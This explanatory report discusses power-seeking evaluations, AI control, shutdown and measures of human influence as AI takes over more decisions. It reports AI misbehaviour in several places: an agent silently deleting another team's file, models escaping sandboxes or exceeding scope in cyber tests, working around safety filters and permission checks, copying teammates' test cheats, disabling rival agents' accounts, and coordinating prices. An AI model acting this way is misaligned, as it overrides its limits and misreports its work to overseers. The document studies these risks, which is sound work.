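Nobody can observe an AI's motives directly, so developers test whether a model is intent-aligned by putting it in situations where misbehaving would benefit it and counting how often it misbehaves. A *power-seeking evaluation* is a test of this kind for attempts to gain unauthorised power or avoid oversight. Companies use these evaluations, together with tests of what a model can do, to help decide whether to release it and with which safeguards.

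### From a temptation to a rate

In one test by the AI security company Gray Swan, an agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. Deleting one 9,100-megabyte file would help, but another team is still using it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that one agent deleted the file and finished without mentioning it. Gray Swan counts such runs as cheating, along with runs where an agent tampers with the scoring.

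Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan runs each variant of a test five times because models don't behave the same way every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

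An average cheating rate doesn't show how cheating varies between scenarios. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company that plans to use the model for something like that one scenario would want to know which pattern produced the score.

Cheating is also not quite the same as power-seeking, since the agent gained no power by deleting the file. Gray Swan still lists the test under loss of control. An agent that ignores a boundary to finish a task might also ignore a boundary that lets people oversee it.

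Other tests check for behavior closer to power-seeking by giving a model the chance to leave its *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less likely to do this in controlled tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

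Developers also monitor ordinary use for misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report released with the model in September, covers monitoring of the model's use by Anthropic staff. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks disabled. Anthropic concluded that it did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue its own goal. The company still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because recent incidents in cyber testing had made it less certain.

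A low rate is less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures on this. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators who examined the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

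### Why a perfect score is compatible with displacement

Even if developers solved this problem and found a model that never cheated, whether or not it suspected a test, the freight company's managers could still lose their influence to it. AISI's July 2026 article *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the concern as a model that pursues a goal "through unintended or unauthorised means", but the managers authorised everything their agents did.

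To score an act as a violation, a tester needs a boundary between what the agent may and may not do, and displacement consists of people moving that boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the freight company makes 1,000 decisions a day and reserves 900 of them for people in the first year. Its agents wrongly make 1% of the reserved decisions themselves, or nine a day. By the fifth year, the managers reserve only 50 decisions. If the agents still overstep on 1% of those, they commit one violation every two days. Violations have fallen eighteenfold, although the agents haven't changed and people now make only about 5% of the decisions.

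Scores on a laboratory test with fixed scenarios would not improve in this misleading way, but the test would miss the change altogether. A tester could try to include displacement by having a manager offer the agent control of pricing, then checking whether the agent warns that the company will soon have nobody who can set prices without it. An agent could pass this test by being honest, and the decision would still belong to the manager. Failing the agent for accepting the offer would be less practical, because the manager is entitled to make it. An agent trained to pass that version would turn down legitimate work, and customers would buy one that accepted it.

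The ordinary tests do matter for the managers' chances of recovering their influence. If the managers decide in the sixth year to take pricing back, they need agents that give up their access when told to. A model that resists would make a costly reversal impossible. Passing the test therefore keeps the reversal possible, but it doesn't give the managers more reason to attempt it or lower its cost.

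### What agents do in groups

Testers usually examine one model at a time, so they can also miss forbidden acts that a model commits only alongside other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the check, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty check, and only 7% of agents working alone did so.

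Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All these agents used the same OpenAI model with fixed weights, so retraining did not cause the difference.

One explanation is that agents take the word "accepted" as permission. When agents were told in a single sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible checks, 30 of 68 cheated without any example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. But the record also shows agents how to cheat, because it contains code that works. That would explain why rejecting a cheat gave so little protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

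In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating three rounds after the first copies appeared if no agent objected, compared with 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty check. Models also differed in how they responded to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

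All the tasks in these experiments were programming problems with one faulty check, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The results are still a good reason to test agents in groups and let them see one another's graded work, as Vaid recommends, but the results don't measure any loss of human influence. Every act counted as cheating was one that people had forbidden, so group testing would extend power-seeking evaluations to more settings but not to authorised acts.

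Conflicting instructions can also bring out behaviour that a test of one agent would miss. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others. The agents soon assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing their rivals' processes. Some newer models handled the conflict much better, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

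### Prices that rise without an agreement

Research on pricing software comes closer to displacement, because the programs broke no instruction. For example, two petrol stations might each pay $10 for a can of fuel, with 100 customers a week who each buy one can from whichever station is cheaper. If both charge $15, they share the customers and earn $250 each per week. One of them could charge $14.99 and earn $499 that week, but if the other responds by selling at cost, neither earns anything afterwards. Over three weeks, the station that undercut its rival makes $499, when it would have made $750 by keeping its price at $15. Two programs that each maximise their own station's profit can learn, without communicating, that undercutting earns them less.

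Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning programs in a simulated market learned through trial and error to charge prices above the competitive level. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no means of communicating. They answered a price cut with a temporary price war, then returned to the higher price.

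Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same effect at real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. In their 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they estimate that adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it and did not change if only one did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since software that only forecast demand better should have helped stations without rivals too. The stations didn't announce what software they used, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how prices moved.

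Language models can coordinate prices much faster. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, gave them the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no private channel, they read a public listings board and matched one another's prices to the penny.

A tester who examined one station's software would see it doing its job of setting a price. The harm appears only in the market as a whole, as it does when firms in the selection model each delegate for sensible reasons. But these studies don't measure loss of human influence either. The station owners chose the software, kept the profits and could remove it at any time. Motorists paid more, so money moved from one group of people to another.

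### Which risks can hold up a release

A *release threshold* is a level of ability or risk at which a company has promised to take steps such as adding safeguards or delaying the release before it goes ahead. The company sets the threshold in advance and tests new models against it. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to do something similar. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, reviews the evidence on AI risks but sets no thresholds.

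| Document | Risks that call for action | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, as Anthropic applied it in September 2026 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, misalignment | No threshold |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | No threshold |
| Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automation of AI research, AI that undermines human control | No threshold |
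| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Not among the four named risks, but a company could add it |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | None, because it is a scientific review | Partly covered, under labour markets and human autonomy |

The same gap appears in other risk assessments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses models for cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, all of which concern what a model can do or might try to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims that could all be true of the freight company's agents, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

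OpenAI's 2025 framework also sets criteria for which risks the company tracks. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either instantaneous or irremediable. Permanent disempowerment would be irremediable by definition, but it would be hard to classify as measurable or severe. There is no agreed measure of it, and the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under relative disempowerment, by contrast, people stay well off and the economy grows. Absolute disempowerment would easily be severe enough, but by then no decision about releasing a model could prevent it.

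Legal definitions of loss of control have a similar limitation. Stix and colleagues quote a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose definition covers an AI system that breaks its instructions, alters its safety constraints without authorisation or subverts shutdown. The freight company's agents do none of these things. The EU code is somewhat more open, because companies are also expected to look for risks beyond the four it names, including risks to society as a whole. A company could therefore list displacement as a risk, but it has little commercial reason to do so.

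The International AI Safety Report comes closest to describing the problem. Its 2025 edition distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which AI systems work against human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI and stop overseeing them because the decisions are too fast and complex to check or because they trust the system. The freight company fits the passive description well by the fifth year. The 2026 edition discusses effects on jobs and the danger that people who rely on AI will check its answers less carefully. Governments can act on the report, but no company has to hold back a model because of it.

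Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A loss of human influence that no AI intends would be a structural risk. The paper puts structural risks out of scope because they often need separate solutions, many of which are new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

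This is a fair account of what a release threshold can do. If Anthropic held back a model because customers might rely on it too much, many of those customers would rely on a competitor's model instead. In the selection model, closing half of the delegating firms delayed the loss of human influence by only eight years, and withholding one product would probably delay it less. Developers should still collect evidence, because they can see which tasks customers hand over and how often anyone checks the results, and outsiders mostly can't.

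### Ruling out one cause and spotting replaceable work

Power-seeking evaluations can give early warning of the scenarios that require an AI with its own goals, the takeover and Christiano's "bang". They could also detect the change that Hendrycks fears, in which competition gradually turns obedient agents into ones that evade oversight, as long as testers repeat them on each new generation. If Davidson is right that humanity is far more likely to lose its influence through misalignment than without it, these evaluations are very valuable. Ruling out misalignment would still leave extreme power concentration, which he considers about as likely.

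Some release thresholds already depend on tests of whether a model can replace people, although the companies set them for other reasons. Anthropic worries that automated AI research could make AI progress dangerously fast, and it judges this risk partly by comparing a model with its own staff. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the model was far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI.

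Outsiders can dispute such a judgement, which makes it more useful than a company's private impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research either. The research group METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons but complains that the company doesn't say what result would have triggered the higher threshold.

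The biology tests also indicate how much expert work a model can save. Specialists had 16 hours to complete a difficult task with Mythos 5.2's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. An expert who could recognise the model's mistakes was still useful, because it misjudged how new its ideas were and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

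A test of this kind can show which work people might soon lose, but not whether they will lose it or what influence they would lose with it. The insurer in Armstrong and Shah's study put only about thirty of 300 proposed uses into operation, so ability is a poor guide to adoption. Most tests of ordinary work aren't tied to any threshold. The Mythos 5.1 system card, for example, lists tests of legal work, office documents and business automation in its chapter on capabilities, where a higher score makes the model more attractive to buyers.

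## Monitoring, containment and shutdown

Tests before release can miss a fault, so developers also build safeguards around models in use. A *control protocol* is a set of safeguards meant to keep an AI's work safe even if the AI is trying to cause harm. Its designers assume the model may be hostile, so they don't have to determine whether it is honest. They restrict what it can reach (containment) and have people or other software check what it does (monitoring).

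Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that monitor an agent's actions as they happen, flag anything unusual, and either halt the agent or pass the case to a person. An agent needs more monitoring the more harm its mistakes could do, the harder they are to undo, and the more freedom it has. For example, an agent that transfers money needs closer monitoring than one that schedules meetings.

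These safeguards suit the takeover scenario and Christiano's "bang", where the harm begins with an act that nobody authorised. If one of the freight company's agents started paying invoices to its own account, a good monitor could stop it. But, like a power-seeking evaluation, the monitor wouldn't flag decisions that the managers have authorised the agents to make. The managers also loosen containment themselves when they give an agent access to the company's accounts, which it needs to draft an investment plan.

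### Whether safeguards slow delegation or spread it

Control protocols might still slow displacement by making AI more expensive. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them, that badly calibrated alarms can overwhelm the people who answer them, and that the market may not reward firms for paying for monitoring. But monitoring might also speed displacement by leading managers to hand over work they would never have trusted to an unmonitored agent.

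The freight company's quotes can show both effects. A quote costs $15 from a clerk or 10 cents from an agent that gets one in ten wrong. Suppose a monitor doubles the agent's running cost, catches half of its mistakes and sends those quotes to a clerk to redo. A less accurate monitor catches the same mistakes but also raises nine false alarms for each mistake it catches, so half of all quotes go to a clerk.

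| Who writes the quote | Average cost if a mistake costs $20 | Average cost if a mistake costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Agent alone | $2.10 | $20.10 |
| Agent with accurate monitor | $1.95 | $10.95 |
| Agent with less accurate monitor | $8.70 | $17.70 |

The software itself hardly affects the result. False alarms matter much more, because each one takes a clerk's time. Where mistakes are expensive, a good monitor leads the company to replace most of the clerks it would keep with a poor one. Requiring a person to approve every quote would preserve more of the clerks' work, but monitoring exists largely to avoid that expense.

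Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, provides some evidence for both effects. Its safeguards are aimed at users who want help with cyberattacks, not at a hostile model, but they raise the same question of how much usefulness to give up for safety. Smaller AI systems called classifiers block requests that look dangerous. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. It later added a stricter classifier, which interrupts routine coding more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports user complaints about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. The safeguards made each use of the model less convenient, but the stricter classifier was also added before the US government allowed the model's return to the public.

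Researchers could find out which effect is larger by studying similar firms that had to introduce monitoring at different times, perhaps because an insurer required it. They would count the decisions that agents make without a person before and after monitoring began. If that number grew more slowly at the monitored firms, the cost of monitoring would be limiting delegation. If it grew faster, and firms stopped reviewing work themselves, monitoring would be increasing delegation. Firms that chose to buy monitoring would be poor evidence, since many of them probably planned to delegate more anyway.

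The second effect will probably outweigh the first as monitors become more accurate. Anthropic's staff already build tools to watch their agents because they can't read everything the agents produce. Monitoring is still worth doing because it prevents real harm, but people shouldn't count on it to keep them in charge.

### What an off switch requires

Shutdown is a separate defence, because an owner can switch off an AI that has done nothing forbidden. Much of the technical worry about shutdown is that an AI might resist it. Suppose developers solve that problem completely, and every AI permits shutdown at any time. Three conditions would still have to hold before anyone could use the switch:

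- *Technical ability*: somebody can reach and stop every copy that matters.
- *Legal authority*: that person has the right to do it, or can order the operator to.
- *Bearable cost*: the people who depend on the AI can manage without it for long enough.

Displacement mainly affects the third condition. Suppose the freight company needs 900 quotes a day and a clerk can write 30. In the first year it employs 30 clerks, so the managers could switch the agents off and still serve every customer. By the fifth year only three clerks remain, and they can write 90 quotes. The switch still works and the managers still have the right to use it, but using it would now stop nine tenths of the company's business.

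Other firms might take over the lost freight, but if a hospital can't read its scans or a bank can't clear payments, people may be hurt before anyone finds a replacement. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes an extreme case in the third version of Critch's production web. Some people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies. The governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so no shutdown takes place.

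Dependence also makes it harder to justify shutting down a hostile AI. Suppose a finance minister sees a 1% chance that the AI running the country's payments will do $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If replacing the AI with slower methods costs $200 million, the minister should switch it off. If replacing it costs $5 billion, the minister should leave it on by the same calculation, even though the risk from the AI is the same. A country that has let displacement go far would need much stronger evidence before switching an AI off, and a scheming AI would try to keep anyone from finding it.

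### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government tested all three conditions, on a small scale, in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for cyberdefence. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic's tests later showed that less capable models could find the same flaws.

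At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The Associated Press reported that evening that the models were offline, in a story ABC News carried as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

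The supplier can withdraw these models worldwide in hours because customers use them over the internet and never hold a copy. However, the shutdown cut off more people than the order targeted, since the order was about foreigners but Americans lost access too.

The government's legal authority was much less certain. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for vetting new models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied instead on export law. It cited a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither power clearly covered customers' use of a chatbot. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export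 bureau had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly objects that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. According to the essay, Commerce would probably reply that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy. A customer sued on 23 June, eleven days after the models went offline. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied on the first evening, so the shutdown took effect before any court could consider whether the order was lawful.

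On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had built the stricter classifier, and access returned on 1 July.

The cutoff was bearable largely because the models were only three days old. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that substantial harm to businesses was unlikely, since most had not yet built the models into their products. Anthropic's older models also stayed available. Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that other models could do most of the same work, and that Europe had not yet deeply integrated leading American models into its public administration or critical infrastructure. Both predicted that a later cutoff would do more harm if customers had come to depend on the model.

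### What users and rivals did

Many users treated the withdrawal as a reason to have more than one supplier. Marchandon's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* reports that Siemens, Renault, the telecoms company Orange and the French software company ChapsVision already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Orange said that Europe needed an AI service that would "never be switched off on a whim". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warning against having only one option. The Edge Singapore reported that France's prime minister announced on 16 June that the civil service would get a tool based on models from Mistral, a French company.

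Few of these users wanted to buy only from their own region. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes businesses that feared isolation would make them inefficient. Forrester advised its clients to keep fallback models ready and to test them before they were needed.

The Chinese company Zhipu launched its GLM-5.2 model one day after the cutoff, and its shares rallied, according to Shen (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*. Zhipu must have prepared the launch earlier, but its founder used the occasion to advertise that the model was fully open. Customers can run an open model on their own servers, where its maker can't switch it off. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and that American export controls can't reach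 them.

American competition also resumed within weeks. OpenAI first showed its GPT-5.6 models to a limited group at the government's request, then released them widely in July. By 12 July, Willison (2026) considered GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class as Fable 5. Anthropic had by then repeatedly postponed charging subscribers extra for Fable 5, and Willison attributes the delays to the new competition.

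Each user's precautions make sense, and they limit the power of any one government. An off switch in Washington gives influence to the head of the Commerce Department, not to a French telecoms customer. But the same precautions make it harder for anyone to shut AI down generally. A company with three suppliers and an open model on its own servers can keep using AI despite almost any order to a single developer. The fallbacks in these accounts are also other AI systems, so they don't help people stay able to do the work themselves.

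### When the user already depends on the model

The Pentagon had found it harder to give up a model a few months earlier. In February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Most had to stop immediately, but PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that the Pentagon got six months because its military platforms already contained the technology. According to Quartz, the US military's Middle East headquarters was still using Anthropic's tools for targeting and intelligence when the United States struck Iran the next day.

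When the Pentagon decided to replace Claude, it was only changing suppliers and could keep using AI throughout. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) found that some military users were delaying the switch and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over.

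Neither case involved giving up AI altogether. The June withdrawal shows that a leading model can be taken away from the public once it is in use, at least while its developer runs it and obeys the law. It provides little evidence about how disruptive a general shutdown would be, because people could turn to other models, which a general shutdown would also remove. Anthropic warned that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if it applied to every developer, but even then businesses would have kept the models they already had.

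A hospital could learn how much its scheduling depends on AI by switching off every AI it uses for that work on a planned day, with extra staff standing by, and recording how many patients wait longer and which tasks nobody remembers how to do. If it repeated this each year, its managers would see shutdown becoming more disruptive while they could still train people.

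## Measuring how much influence people still have

A hospital that switched off its AI for a day each year would learn how dependent it had become. Kulveit and colleagues want comparable measurements for economies, cultures and states. Measurement is one of four kinds of response they propose:

1. *Measure* how much influence people have lost, and watch for further losses.
2. *Limit AI's influence*, for instance by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or by taxing revenue from AI.
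3. *Strengthen human influence*, for instance through faster democratic processes or AI delegates that represent people's interests.
4. *Align whole systems*, which means working out how an economy or a state full of AI could go on serving people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a robust response needs progress on all four approaches, but also states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. According to the paper, limits on AI would probably mostly buy time, and there is no compelling picture yet of what an aligned system would look like. 80,000 Hours also thinks it is unclear which interventions are best.

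The other three responses depend partly on measurement. For example, a government that taxes AI to protect people's influence needs to know whether the tax is working. But designers of a measure of influence have little to calibrate it against, because no economy is known to be fully under human influence.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its "collective capacity to set and reset goals" that determine its future. On this definition, a good indicator would show whether people could still change course, even while they are happy with the present one, but most of the proposed indicators measure something easier.

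### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of output that workers receive as pay, while the rest goes to owners. It measures how much the economy still needs human work, and so how much protection people get from being needed. It is easy to look up. The US figure was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

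This complicates the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share has stayed around 60% for over a century. Their measure covers the whole economy, while the bureau's series, which has fallen a long way, covers businesses outside farming.

AI can't have caused most of the fall in workers' share of U.S. national income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so roughly 7 to 10 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were already gone about a decade before ChatGPT. The share fell by almost a point between the first and second quarters of 2026, while corporate profits rose 9%, but one quarter is weak evidence of a new trend.

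Labour's share of income can be a misleading measure of human influence. It may fall while people keep influence as shareholders, and it may hold steady while they lose influence, because the salary of a manager who approves whatever an AI recommends counts as labour income.

### Jobs and layoffs

Employment figures come out every month and attract far more attention. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Rainey explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that the workforce shrank by about 178,000.

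The unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. If 41 people in a workforce of 1,000 have no job, the rate is 4.1%. If one of them stops looking, the rate becomes 40 out of 999, or 4.0%, even though nobody has found a job. Economists disagreed about which figure mattered. Rainey quotes one who called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs.

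Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 75,321 cuts for November and 692,510 for the year so far, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. But cuts blamed on AI rose 160% from the year before, to 142,393 for the year so far, including 20,992 in November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's figures. Employers blamed AI for 28% of November's cuts and 21% of the year's.

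The monthly count varies widely, and employers blamed AI for only about 1,200 layoffs in October. But the range of employers citing AI has widened. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes a Challenger executive as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite it too, as part of long-term plans for how their work gets done.

These counts depend on what employers choose to say. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) doubts that AI is the whole explanation, because there is still little evidence that it makes workplaces more productive. The counts also leave out jobs that employers never create, so they would miss the company that cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%. Even taken at face value, they put this year's AI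 layoffs at less than 0.1% of American jobs.

AI also creates jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023 with 319,000 extra construction jobs tied to data centres, using figures compiled by Goldman Sachs. The larger number of new jobs doesn't show that people are keeping their influence, because construction workers have no say over which decisions a data centre's computers will take over, and their jobs may end when the building is finished.

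### An office that keeps all its staff

No wave of AI layoffs arrived in 2026, though Goldman thinks it is only delayed. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions sceptics who think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, a company might keep its staff long after it stops needing their judgement.

Suppose an office of 100 people handles 1,000 decisions a day. In the first year, AI only drafts the decisions and nothing happens until the next morning, so the staff can reverse 900 of them. By the fifth year, the AI carries out each decision within seconds and other firms' systems act on it at once, so the staff can reverse only 100. The share of decisions they can reverse has fallen from 90% to 10%, but unemployment and layoff figures don't reflect this because the office still employs 100 people. If the office has also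 raised their pay, the official statistics may even look better.

Employment can also collapse while people keep the ability to correct the AI. Another office might dismiss 90 of its 100 staff, while the remaining ten can still reverse 900 decisions a day. Influence has then moved from the 90 to the ten, which is power concentration.

The first office could measure its problem directly by picking 50 recent decisions at random and asking staff to undo them, or to rehearse undoing them when actually doing so would cause harm. If staff can undo only five within a week at an acceptable cost, the office has a good estimate of how little they can reverse. It would also need to weight the decisions by importance, because one investment plan can matter more than a year of routine quotes.

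### AI's share of output and of decisions

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's. Ordinary accounts record income from an AI system as a return on capital, like rent from a warehouse, because it normally goes to the system's owner. A separate figure would show how much of the economy runs on AI rather than on machines in general.

AI's measured share of the work would depend heavily on how the work is valued. The freight company's agents write 900 quotes a day at 10 cents each, while a clerk costs $15 a quote. The agents' daily work is therefore worth $90 at the price the company pays for it, or $13,500 at the price people would have charged. A disadvantage of using the price the company pays is that AI's measured share could shrink as AI gets cheaper, even while it does more of the work.

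Goldman's tracker provides some rough substitutes. According to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), 25% of US companies now use AI, and annual investment in AI hardware in the US has risen by $697 billion since 2022. A firm that uses AI to tidy its emails counts the same in the first figure as one that lets AI set prices. The second figure measures what companies spend on AI, which may differ greatly from what AI produces.

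The share of major decisions made by AI is a more direct measure of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of big corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and how much money they spend unsupervised. Unlike power-seeking evaluations, which count what a model does without permission, these figures would count what people have permitted it to do. The spending figure is easier to collect, because a company's payment records can show whether anyone approved a transaction. For the decision figure, somebody has to judge who "primarily" made each decision. The freight company's board approves every investment plan, so a survey might record 100% of those decisions as human even if AI primarily made them.

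Counting how often people overrule an AI isn't enough to measure their influence, because a low number could mean that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. He judged it a false alarm instead of following procedure and reporting an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. Petrov's influence was his ability to disbelieve the computer on that one occasion, which an average over ordinary days would barely have shown.

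Fujimoto and Benz warn that armed forces may lose human control in steps too small to notice until they have already ceded authority. They suggest following the same systems over years but concede that researchers still lack a formal definition of what to track.

### Who writes the culture and the law

The proposed cultural indicator is the share of widely consumed content that people, not AI, mainly create. It shows whether ideas still need human authors to spread. Limiting it to widely consumed content matters because a count of everything published could overstate human influence. For example, people might write 900 of the 1,000 articles published in a day, while the 100 written by AI attract 80% of the reading.

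Collecting the figure would require audience data, which platforms hold, and a reliable way to recognise AI's work. Authorship is also hard to define. A columnist may have AI write up her own argument, or put her name to an argument that AI suggested. The two articles could look alike, even though her ideas shaped only the first. Human authorship also doesn't guarantee human influence if a recommendation system decides which writers people see. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking people's relationships with AI systems. This is closer to the subject of *Who's in Charge?*, which looked for disempowerment in individual chatbot conversations.

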